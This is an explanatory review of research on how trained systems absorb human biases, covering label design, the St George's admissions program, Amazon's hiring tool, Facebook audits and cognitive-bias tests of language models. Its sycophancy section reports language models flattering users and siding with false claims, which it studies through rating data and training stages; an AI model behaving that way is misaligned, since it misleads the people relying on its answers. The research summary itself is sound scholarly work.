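Balagopalan and colleagues tested other explanations. Workers applying the rule might have been more lenient because they knew the setting, since an outfit that looks revealing in an office might not at a party. The researchers told a third group what the descriptions were for, such as judging whether clothes were suitable for an office or school, without giving them the rule. This group's answers still differed from those of the workers who applied the rule. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, instead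 of whether it broke the rule, made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the reasons before the verdict.

The researchers suspect that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation. Calling a medium-sized dog large is a small mistake in a description, but a more serious one if the owner could lose the dog. The team did not test this explanation directly, according to *Study*, Zewe's MIT news article on the research.

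The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them on new items. They took the verdicts of workers who knew the rule to be the correct answers. In all four settings, models trained on descriptions were less accurate than models trained on verdicts and more often found violations where there were none. Accuracy fell by about as much as when the researchers made 20% to 40% of the training labels wrong or discarded 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, replacing the descriptions with verdicts raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, while switching to a larger model raised it by 2.1. The figures for comments are less certain than the rest because those models' performance varied a lot.

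Averaging over more annotators would not solve this. If 55% of people say that a skirt is short but only 40% say that it breaks a rule against short skirts, a model that gives the most common answer will find a violation when trained on the descriptions but not when trained on the verdicts. The harshness comes from the developer's choice of question rather than from a bias copied from human decisions, because the people who applied the rule were more lenient.

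Whether the harsher model is worse depends on what the rule is for. A school that wants to reproduce its staff's usual decisions should train on verdicts, while one that thinks its staff let too many sugary meals through might prefer descriptions and regard the leniency as the error. The data can't show which is right, because nobody has an independent measure of how much sugar is too much. A developer can find out how much the choice of labels matters by having people apply the rule to a sample of new cases and comparing their verdicts with the model's.

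The size of the gap in real workplaces is unknown. The workers judged photographs and comments under invented rules, and their answers had no consequences for real people. Housing officers who decide for a living whether tenants can keep their dogs might be even more reluctant to find a violation, or might have learned to apply the rule exactly as written.

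## Deployed systems: audits and investigations

Organisations were using software to imitate their staff's decisions long before modern machine learning. In the 1980s St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a computer program to choose which applicants to interview, and an official inquiry later examined how it worked. Few later systems are as well documented, because companies rarely publish how they trained a model and rarely let outsiders test it.

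### A written rule at St George's

St George's received between 2,000 and 2,500 applications a year, and its assessors rejected about three quarters of them on the written form alone. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the assessors, wanted to save his colleagues this work and make their decisions more consistent. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how they screened applicants and wrote a program to mimic them. Franglen worked out the rules himself, whereas a modern developer would have a training program find them. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) report in *A Blot on the Profession*, a *British Medical Journal* editorial, that he kept adjusting the program until its gradings had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's. In 1979 the program and the staff both graded that year's applicants, and by 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

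The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. A non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score, and women lost three points on average, whatever their academic record.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, discovered this in late 1986. Collier (2020), in *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls walking past an office where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications. At Collier's request, Evans entered the same applicant first as a white man and then as a woman who was not white. The score rose from 19 to 37. A higher score was worse, so the school would have interviewed the man and rejected the woman. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties.

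Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality. The commission's inquiry, published in February 1988, found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or origin. The school accepted the findings and changed its admissions procedures, according to a ministerial answer in the UK Parliament (*St. George's Medical School*, 1988). It also offered places to three people it had rejected.

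The school had relied on the close match with the panel as evidence that the program worked. If the panel marked these applicants down, a version of the program without the penalties would have matched it slightly less well, so adjusting the program for the closest match favoured discrimination. Lowry and Macpherson conclude that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected existing bias. They are probably right about the direction of the bias, but the close match is weak evidence of its size. The penalties changed the result for at most about 3% of applicants, so penalties somewhat larger or smaller than the staff's own could have produced a similar correlation.

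Writing the rule down made the discrimination much easier to prove. Evans could change only the name on an application and run it through the computer again in moments, whereas a human assessor can't forget an application and read it afresh. The school's admissions figures had looked good beside its neighbours'. About 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School, but nobody could tell whether either figure was fair without knowing how many such people had applied to each school. Discrimination elsewhere was harder to establish, because researchers could compare success rates but had no written rule to inspect. Russell and Laurance (1998), writing in *The Independent*, describe a study of 12,000 applications made in 1997, which found that 18 of 27 medical schools had disadvantaged applicants from ethnic minorities.

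Someone still has to examine the rule such a program uses. Collier says that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. He also says that when Evans raised concerns in 1984, his manager told him to keep quiet. The commission criticised staff who did not know what the program contained, and those who knew but failed to report it. It recommended that everyone involved in selection find out how such a program works, and that application forms ask about race so that schools could compare acceptance rates.

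### What Reuters reported about Amazon

Amazon's recruiting tool is probably the most cited example of a hiring algorithm that discriminated, but the public evidence is thin. Nearly all of it comes from one news report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relies on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

They told Dastin that a team in Edinburgh began work in 2014 and built 500 models, each for a specific type of job and location. The models recognised about 50,000 terms from past applicants' résumés, and the tool gave candidates between one and five stars. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured",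 which appeared more often on male engineers' résumés. Amazon removed the effect of the terms it had found, but could not rule out that the models would pick up others.

Retellings often add that the tool learned from Amazon's own hiring decisions or workforce. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman suggests that the women's colleges lost points because few of Amazon's existing engineers had attended them. Dastin says only that the models learned from patterns in résumés submitted over ten years, mostly by men, and does not say what the models were trained to predict.

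Whether a shortage of women among applicants leads to a penalty depends on what the model is trained to do. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply, and the company hires 10% of each. A model trained to predict who gets hired would have no basis for penalising the word "women's". It would penalise the word if the company had hired 10% of the men and only 5% of the women. But Amazon's team also wanted to search the web for people worth recruiting. If the team trained its models to find people who resembled past applicants, the models could have penalised the word even if recruiters had treated every applicant fairly, because it would be rarer on those applicants' résumés than among the public. Amazon's tool may therefore have reproduced a prejudice in hiring, or it may have marked women down because fewer of them had applied in the past.

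It is also unclear whether the tool affected anyone's application. Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone, and the company did not dispute that they had looked. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* attributes the end of the project to the risk of further discrimination. Dastin also gives another reason, that the tool often recommended unqualified people and produced almost random results. Such a tool is a poor example of a model that faithfully reproduces human judgement, whatever its effect on women.

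### Quick choices as training data

Social media companies train their algorithms largely on clicks, reactions and viewing times, which people produce with much less thought than admissions staff and recruiters give to their decisions. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) argue in *Automating Automaticity* that algorithms trained on such behaviour learn more prejudice than people would endorse on reflection, because stereotypes and gut reactions affect quick choices more than careful ones.

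They express this in a simple model of a user who sees a post:

chance of a click = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*u*(1 − *b*·*g*)))

Here *u* is the value the user would place on the post after some thought, and *g* is 1 if the post comes from outside the user's own group and 0 otherwise. The prejudice *b* is larger when the user chooses quickly. If *u* is 1, the chance of a click on a post from the user's own group is 73%. For an equally valuable post from the other group, it is 71% if *b* is 0.1 and 65% if *b* is 0.4. The formula makes sense only for posts the user values, because if *u* is negative, prejudice makes a click more likely.

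If posts differ in no other recorded way, a gap of two percentage points is enough for an algorithm that ranks by predicted clicks to put every post from the user's own group above every post from the other group.

To test whether haste increases the prejudice, Agan and colleagues asked people in the United States to choose four films from a list of 42. They presented each film as a stranger's recommendation and randomly assigned the stranger a name that suggested a particular race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and a message saying that this was plenty of time. The others had five minutes, a warning that this was not much, and a clock counting down in milliseconds. The researchers then trained a separate model for each condition, using data from 70% of its participants, and had both models rank films for the same remaining participants.

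The table shows how much more often people chose a film when the recommender shared their race or gender, and how many places higher the models ranked it.

| Participants | Choices, unrushed | Choices, rushed | Ranking, trained on unrushed choices | Ranking, trained on rushed choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 981 people, broadly representative by race | +1.4 points | +3.1 points | 1.0 place | 2.7 places |
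| 753 white men | +0.8 points | +0.5 points | 1.9 places | 3.3 places |

The first experiment supports the theory. Participants chose about 18% of the films recommended by people outside their group, so an advantage of 3.1 points for their own group's recommendations is substantial. The paper's text gives 1.4 points for unrushed participants, but its regression table gives 0.9, which is not statistically significant. By either figure, rushed participants favoured their own group more.

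In the second experiment, rushing people did not make their choices more biased, and neither the rushed nor the unrushed participants showed a clear preference. Yet the model trained on rushed choices favoured the participants' own group more than the other model did. Agan and colleagues see this as evidence that algorithms can make a hidden bias visible, since a model averages away much of the unrelated variation in people's choices. Averaging can reveal a real bias, but each ranking came from a single trained model, and a chance difference in its training data would move all of one group's films in the same direction. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that haste matters.

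A better test may be available soon. *Automating Automaticity: Online Lab Experiments* (2025), the same team's entry in a public trial registry, describes two new experiments with 1,600 white men in each. Rushed participants have five minutes in one and one minute in the other, because the researchers do not know how much time pressure makes choices automatic. Each experiment should be able to detect an effect of 2.1 percentage points, about the same as in the first experiment. The entry, last updated in July 2025, contains no results.

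### Two Facebook algorithms

Agan and colleagues also audited two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts, and People You May Know suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 users, people reported thinking more carefully about whom to add as a friend than about which posts to react to. If the theory is right, News Feed should have learned more prejudice than People You May Know.

In the United States, 662 people shared their screens during a video call. For each of the first 60 items in News Feed, a researcher noted whether a person or a company had posted it, and the apparent race of each person. Participants rated how much they wanted to see each personal post on a scale from 1 to 7. About 440 of them also rated how familiar they were with each of their first 60 friend suggestions. The researchers did not mention race, and none of the 50 participants they asked about the study's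 purpose guessed it. The team repeated the audit with 200 people in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims.

The table shows how much higher the algorithms placed people from the user's own group, after accounting for the user's ratings.

| Country and groups | News Feed | People You May Know | Largest advantage that the People You May Know data allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, by race | 1.19 places | None detected | 0.19 places |
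| India, by religion | 1.11 places | None detected | 0.84 places |

An advantage of 1.19 places is small in a list of 60, but users' ratings of how much they wanted to see a post also had only a modest effect on its position. In the American data, a rating one standard deviation higher moved a post up by 1.7 places, so being from the user's own group had about 70% as large an effect. Participants did not rate their own group's posts more highly, so the algorithm was not simply following their stated wishes.

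The evidence that News Feed is more biased than People You May Know is convincing in the United States. In India, the estimate for People You May Know is so imprecise that its bias could be nearly as large as News Feed's.

As the researchers acknowledge, it is much less certain that automatic behaviour caused the contrast, because they could not see how either algorithm worked or what data Facebook had trained it on. The algorithms also do different jobs, and participants rated posts by interest but possible friends by familiarity. Another explanation is that News Feed promotes the close friends people interact with most, who may more often be of their own race. The result held when the researchers excluded family members, but close friends could still account for part of it.

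The audit compared News Feed with what users said they wanted, not with what they would have read without it. If Facebook showed posts in chronological order, users might scroll past friends from other groups just as often, or more often. Finding out would require randomly assigning some users an unranked feed. St George's is unusual in allowing a comparison with human decisions, because Franglen wrote his program to copy the staff, and the staff graded the same applicants as the program in 1979. Most outside auditors have neither the training records nor human decisions on the same cases, so they can show that a system treats two groups differently, but not why, or whether people would have done better.

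### Inferring the judgement behind the behaviour

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, describe a more general difficulty. Developers can record what people do but often want to know what those people prefer or believe, which they must infer from the behaviour. The researchers compare this to sonar, which relies on the physics of sound in water to convert an echo's travel time into a distance. Inferring preferences or beliefs from behaviour likewise requires a theory of how people turn preferences and knowledge into actions.

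Their main example is an imaginary pantry that orders food based on what its owner eats. The owner likes crisps but buys only small bags, because she finishes whatever is in front of her. The pantry replaces the small bags with larger and larger ones. It predicts her eating well, and more data would improve the predictions but bring them no closer to what she wants.

The same problem arises when developers train models to copy experts. A hospital that trains a model on radiologists' readings wants their best judgement of each X-ray, but records what they decided on a particular occasion. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues cite research suggesting that errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift, and argue that a model would automate such errors along with the expertise. This is too strong for errors caused by fatigue, because random mistakes would mostly average out. But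 if tired radiologists' mistakes are mainly missed tumours, the model will keep part of that bias and apply it to every patient, including those whose scans a rested radiologist would have read.

A hospital could correct for fatigue by recording how long each radiologist had been working, including that information in the model's training data, and then using the model to predict the reading a radiologist would give at the start of a shift. The chess network with access to the clock improved in much the same way when researchers set its clock input to show plenty of time. This method works only for errors that vary with something the hospital can record. Baseball umpires, even when rested, call strikes in a shorter, wider oval than the rectangular zone defined in the rule book, and a model trained on their calls would learn the oval.

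Agan and colleagues propose that developers measure how automatic each user behaviour is and use the differences between behaviours to estimate the prejudice in each. For example, a platform might find that users pause over posts from their own group much more often than over other posts, but comment on both almost equally.

Extrapolating beyond the recorded behaviours requires an assumption about how prejudice changes as people think harder. Suppose a platform scores pausing at 9 for automaticity and commenting at 6, and the gaps between groups are 6 and 4 percentage points respectively. If the gap shrinks in a straight line as automaticity falls, it disappears at a score of zero, and none of it reflects a considered preference. If the gap stops shrinking below a score of 6, 4 points remain however carefully people choose. Data on these two behaviours cannot show which assumption is right,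 so Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues call for psychologists to develop mathematical models of automatic behaviour. Most existing theories predict that haste increases stereotyping, but not by how much.

Surveys offer a more direct solution. A platform can ask a small sample of users which posts they want to see, train a model to predict where clicks differ from those answers, and correct the ranking for everyone. It does not need to decide in advance which groups might be at a disadvantage. However, the method relies on users' answers, and people may give the answer they think they should give. Agan and colleagues accept that nobody can measure a person's true preferences with certainty. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms As a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, suggest that algorithms could instead help people work out what they would choose after considering all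 the available information.

### When a system produces its own training data

Deploying a system changes the records its developer will use to train the next version. From 1982, the program did all of St George's initial screening, so the school's recent screening decisions were the program's own. If Franglen had checked an updated version against those decisions, the two would have matched almost perfectly, and the program's penalties would have looked like established practice. Something similar can happen when a person takes a model's advice and then labels the data used to train it again.

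Agan and colleagues tested part of this loop in a third film experiment, in which all the participants were rushed white men. Some saw the films in random order and others in an order set by the model trained on rushed choices in the second experiment. That model placed films recommended by people of the participants' own race or gender about eight places higher than the rest. Participants chose these films 0.8 percentage points more often when the order was random, too small a difference to distinguish from chance, and 4.3 points more often when the model set the order.

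A developer who retrained the model on the second group's choices would see a much stronger preference than the first group had shown, and most of it would come from the order of the list. People start at the top and often stop before the end. The researchers did not train another model on these choices, so the experiment does not show whether the bias would keep growing or stabilise.

The evidence from Facebook is weaker. Agan and colleagues report that people from the user's own racial group wrote 44.7% of the posts users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten in News Feed and 59.9% of the last ten they had reacted to or commented on. They describe this as a double penalty, in which the algorithm favours the user's own group and the user then favours it again. But the paper's other figures imply that the 50.5% is a share of all posts, including those by companies, which belong to neither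 group. Among personal posts, the user's own group wrote about 63% of those in the first ten places and 60% of all those recorded. If people mostly react to personal posts, the 59.9% is no higher than it would be if they ignored race. *Biases in the Facebook News Feed* (2018), an earlier audit conducted around the Italian elections, found that the algorithm tended to reinforce the political leaning suggested by the pages a user had liked, but the audit did not follow what happened when Facebook trained on the resulting behaviour.

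Eye-tracking studies showed that people click on highly ranked results partly because they see them first, and search engineers now correct for this when they learn from clicks. Suppose everyone looks at the first result but only half look at the second, and 10% of all users click on the first and 6% on the second. Then 12% of the people who look at the second result click on it, so it should move up. The correction depends on a good estimate of how many people look at each position. It also doesn't remove any prejudice that affects which results people choose after seeing them.

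## Behavioural tests of language models

Each model in the earlier sections learned from one kind of decision, such as bail rulings or chess moves. A language model learns from text on almost every subject and then goes through further training, so its biases could have several sources. Researchers usually test for biases by giving models the questions psychologists give people. With copies of a model from different points in its training, they can also find out when a bias appeared.

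### Text, example answers and ratings

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes three training stages that most developers now follow. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. People wrote most of that text, and a model cannot predict it well without picking up some of their mistakes and prejudices. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on requests paired with good answers, which may come from people or from other language models. In preference training, the developer uses ratings of which of two answers to the same request is better.

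The developer often fits a reward model to the raters' choices. It gives every answer a score, and the usual formula connecting scores to choices is

chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(score of A − score of B)))

The training program adjusts the scores until these chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The developer then trains the language model to give answers that score highly. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a flattering answer to a blunt one that is just as accurate. The flattering answer scores about 0.4 higher. A language model trained only to maximise its score would flatter everyone, even though 40% of raters preferred the blunt answer. Developers usually limit how far this training can change the model, which makes the effect less extreme. Some methods do without a reward model and train the language model directly on the choices.

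### Swapping the example answers

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether biases come from pretraining or from the example answers used in fine-tuning. They took the pretrained versions of two models, OLMo and T5, and fine-tuned each separately on its own example answers and on the other model's. They repeated each combination three times, changing only random settings such as the order of the examples, which produced twelve models. Models that share the source of their biases, whether pretraining or example answers, should have similar biases.

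The researchers measured 32 biases. For 30 of them, they used a set of 30,000 tests from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). Each test compares a model's answers to two versions of a question, one neutral and one containing something likely to sway people. In a test of anchoring, for example, the neutral version asks what percentage to allocate to some purpose, and the other version first asks whether it should be more than 74%. A model that gives a higher percentage in the second case gets a positive score, up to 1. A negative score means the model's answer shifted in the opposite direction from people's.

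Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models trained on the same example answers. On a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how cleanly the models fall into groups, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping by example answers scored 0.03. Both scores are low, so even models with the same pretraining differed a good deal. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

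Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases, but their pretrained models showed little bias on one test. It measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. T5 scored −0.03 before fine-tuning and 0.50 after, while OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. After the swap, most versions of each model were biased in the same direction as the original. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have brought out a tendency whose direction pretraining had already set.

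That direction may not have come from human text. OLMo's negative score is the reverse of the human bias, so the model can't simply have copied it from people. The two models also differ in their internal design, and the experiment could not separate the effect of design from the effect of the text.

### Sycophancy and the people who rate answers

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when a good answer would not. It is the best-known example of a mistake that models may have learned from raters. A rater who wants accurate answers but picks one that confirms her own opinion makes an error of judgement. If enough raters do this, a reward model trained on their choices will learn to score agreement highly.

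*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined a set of human ratings that Anthropic had used for training. The researchers described each pair of answers by 23 features and used these to predict which answer the rater had chosen, with 71.3% accuracy on new pairs. Other things being equal, raters were more likely to choose the answer that matched the user's beliefs. Many later papers named preference training as the main cause of sycophancy, but few checked whether models were already sycophantic before it.

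Users are often right, so an answer that agrees with them is often correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used a language model to judge both how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was sound. The model's judgements matched human experts' about 92% of the time. The table shows results for three sets of human ratings. The last two columns give the share of pairs in which raters chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

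| Ratings | Who chose | All claims | False claims about moral or personal matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Paid online workers | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The 2023 finding came from part of HH-RLHF. In those ratings, the preference for agreement was stronger when the user had made a correct factual claim (14.5 points) than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Some of the apparent preference for flattery was therefore probably a preference for correct answers. The Chatbot Arena ratings are more worrying because the preference for agreement was stronger when the user was wrong. Developers who train on ratings can therefore get quite different results depending on whom they ask for ratings and how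 they ask.

Yang and colleagues tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training to find out when sycophancy appears. In the first of three tests, a user disputes a correct answer, and the researchers record whether the model abandons it. In the second, a user describes himself and his beliefs and then asks which of two positions the model supports. In the third, the researchers check the model's personal advice for flattery and evasion. The table gives the average score of the three models, with higher numbers meaning more sycophancy.

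| Test | After pretraining | After example answers | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agreeing with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flattery and evasion in advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training, which raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest rise in the advice test came with the example answers. On matters of opinion, the pretrained models sided with the user 72% of the time, whereas a neutral model would do so half the time. They may have been predicting the text well rather than flattering the user, since a text that begins with a conservative describing his beliefs usually goes on to express conservative opinions.

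Preference training still pushed the models towards sycophancy, as expected. By a measure based on the models' internal activity, the answers that raters chose were more sycophantic on average than those they rejected. But the example answers were roughly as sycophantic as the rating data, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many of them. For OLMo 3, the biggest rise in agreement with users' opinions (11.7 points) came in the final training stage, which rewarded answers a computer could check.

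These results suggest that raters explain less of the effect than researchers had assumed, but raters may still have contributed. Many of the example answers were written by larger commercial models that had already been through preference training, so the small models could have learned the raters' tastes from those answers. Yang and colleagues could not test this because the companies do not publish their training data.

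Having a language model do the rating can also encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI rater favour agreement. They then trained a small model with AI raters whose instructions either emphasised or played down these values. Emphasising them raised unwarranted agreement by about 3 percentage points. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The researchers produced a larger increase, of 7 points across 14 models, without any training, by placing a profile of the user before the question.

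### Centaur, a model trained on choices in experiments

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) set out to copy human behaviour, including its irrational parts. They collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices, and rewrote every experiment as text. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict each choice. The resulting decision-trained model, Centaur, covers gambling, memory, learning and many other tasks.

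The researchers kept a tenth of the participants out of the training data for testing. On average, Centaur gave the choice a person made a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama before this training and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for the task. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the reported error scores.) Centaur also predicted people's answers to logic questions better than Llama did, although its training data contained no experiments on logic.

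Centaur also reproduced some human weaknesses. In one experiment, people had to predict the moves of either another person or an artificial player in simple economic games, and they did better when predicting a person. So did Centaur, which was right 64% of the time for human players and 35% for artificial ones. In another game, some people work out how their choices lead to rewards, while others repeat whatever was rewarded last time. When Centaur played on its own, some runs resembled the first strategy, some the second, and others a mixture, as with people.

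Centaur can therefore reproduce noise as well as bias. This is useful for planning experiments, but anyone who asked it for advice would get typical human choices. In a test of how people explore unfamiliar options, it earned about as many points as people did (54.1 against 52.8).

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur predicts behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought, so it cannot be a theory of the mind. This is a serious problem for psychologists who want an explanation, but it matters less for whether a model can learn human errors, which requires only that its choices match people's. Without a known mechanism, though, it is hard to tell whether the match would hold for decisions unlike those in the experiments, such as a judge's or a doctor's.

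### Moral choices

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four commercial chatbots with a representative sample of 285 Americans. The 13 dilemmas included whether to report wrongdoing at work and whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The chatbots recommended doing nothing more often than people did, a tendency known as omission bias.

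The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. Suppose an employee asks a chatbot whether she should report a colleague for fraud, and it says no. If she asks whether she should keep quiet, it may also say no. At least one of those answers must be wrong by any moral standard. People did not show this bias. Both results held up in a second experiment with 474 people and in a third that used everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

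Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, describes a final experiment in which researchers looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, the version Meta had trained as a chatbot, and Centaur. Only the chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases. Training it to behave as its developer and users wanted seems to have introduced these biases or made them much stronger, while training Centaur on people's actual choices did not.

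This conflicts less with Itzhak and colleagues' results than it first appears to. They too found little bias in pretrained models on some tests and much more after fine-tuning. They also found that the same fine-tuning can shift two pretrained models in different directions, so a finding about Llama's chatbot training may not apply to a chatbot built on another model.

There is no agreed correct answer to who should receive a kidney, so a model that differs from people is not necessarily wrong. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025, presented at a conference in 2026), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues gave each model 14 choices between two patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. They repeated each choice 60 times and compared the model's answers with those of people in an earlier study.

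People chose the less popular patient 17.3% of the time, while the models did so between 0.2% and 6.2% of the time. The researchers set the temperature to 1, so a low temperature doesn't explain the low figures. The models were very consistent, but some applied priorities that most people don't share. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependants, whereas most people favoured those with more. In a separate set of choices, people generally gave more weight to age than to drinking, and many of the models did the reverse.

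Training on human choices made the models' choices more like people's. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on other decisions by the same people. The best of the four, Qwen 3, predicted 58% of these correctly before fine-tuning and 77% after. A simple decision tree did just as well, at 78%.

When the researchers also let people and models flip a coin, the fine-tuned models learned to do so, but often in different cases from people. More than 60% of the models' coin flips came where the person had made a choice, and the models did not flip in more than three quarters of the cases where the person had. Part of this failure may be unavoidable, because a person's hesitation over a particular pair of patients may be noise.

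### Which biases are weaker or stronger than in people

Whether models are more biased than people depends on the task. *AI is only human*, an investment newsletter's account of experiments by Bini and colleagues, reports that most models answered statistical questions rationally but resembled people when choosing between options. Llama was an exception, as it chose more rationally but made more human-like mistakes in statistics.

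A language model can reason correctly about statistics and still judge people inconsistently. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) describes models that could correctly combine evidence with background rates, but condemned an imaginary person for drawing the same kind of conclusion. The person had judged that a man was more likely than a woman to be the doctor in a story. *Uprzedzony jak… AI?* (Mielnik, 2026) reports that people rated this person's fairness at about 3 out of 7, while GPT-4o usually gave a 2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the lowest possible rating.

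Two more comparisons found larger biases in models than in people. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports that GPT-4's clinical recommendations were often more biased than those of practising doctors. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* describes a game in which players pay to uncover prizes before choosing a basket. Misleading hints about which basket to choose swayed the 14 models tested more than they swayed people.

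| Tendency | Models compared with people | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in questions about statistics | Weaker | GPT, Claude and Gemini |
| Biases in choosing between options | Similar on many tasks | GPT, Claude and Gemini |
| Varied answers about who should get a kidney | Weaker | Eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Preferring inaction in moral dilemmas | Stronger | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 |
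| Answering "no" however the question is worded | Stronger (absent in people) | The same four |
| Biases in clinical recommendations | Often stronger | GPT-4 |
| Condemning a statistical judgement as unfair | Stronger | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Following misleading hints | Stronger | 14 models, up to the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families |

Developers have since replaced nearly all of these models, and a bias found in GPT-4o may be weaker, stronger or absent in its successors. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that a smaller bias doesn't necessarily make a model a better decision-maker. A model could be unaffected by a misleading anchor and still give a poor estimate because it lacks the relevant facts.

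Another problem is that famous test questions probably appear in models' pretraining data, along with papers that discuss them. A model may therefore answer a well-known puzzle correctly and still make the same mistake in a new situation. Training on descriptions of an error could also teach a model to make it. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, studied social proof, the tendency to favour an option because other people chose it. GPT-4o and Qwen favoured the popular option even when the description made clear that people's behaviour did not reflect their preferences. The researchers warn that scientific papers about biases could become self-fulfilling in this way.

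Small changes in wording can also affect a model's answers more than the bias a researcher wants to measure. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral judgements. They concluded that earlier findings about those judgements could not be upheld. Cheung and colleagues reduced this risk by testing several equivalent wordings. A bias that appears under only one wording is weak evidence that the model learned it from people.

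### Stereotypes from a model's own trials

A model can also develop a bias while it works, without learning it from anyone. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, showed this with a hiring game that psychologists had already tried on people. The player fills 40 vacancies in an invented town. One applicant from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, applies for each job. The player chooses one and immediately learns whether the hire succeeded. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know this.

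Suppose the first doctor the player hires is a Tufa, who succeeds. The player then hires another Tufa doctor, who also succeeds. The player never finds out that the other groups would have done equally well. This is a version of the selective labels problem in which the player's own choices create the gaps in its data. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2021), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, had proposed this process as an explanation of human stereotypes.

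Wu and colleagues measured how unevenly players spread their hires from each group across four types of job. One type included doctors and teachers, for example, and another included janitors and cashiers. Their index is 0 if every group's hires are spread evenly, and 2 if every group works in only one type of job.

| Player | Index |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Leading models, average | 1.39 |
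| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

The models sorted the groups more rigidly than people did, and newer and larger models were more rigid than older and smaller ones. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku. Newer models usually do better on standard tests of social bias, which consist of unconnected questions and so give a model no chance to learn from its own decisions.

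Prejudices in the training text are unlikely to explain the sorting, because the groups are fictional and usually ended up in different jobs each time a model played. The assignments varied about as much between runs as between people. Claude Sonnet 4 is a partial exception. Its assignments were much more alike from run to run when it answered without first writing out its reasoning, so the sound of the names or their order in the question may have influenced it.

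The error in this game is to treat a few early successes as evidence that the groups differ. Hiring the same group again is not in itself irrational, since every choice has the same chance of success. The player's goal was to make good hires, and sorting the groups did not make them worse. People who had played the game rated some groups as more competent or caring than others, whereas the evidence for the models comes from whom they hired.

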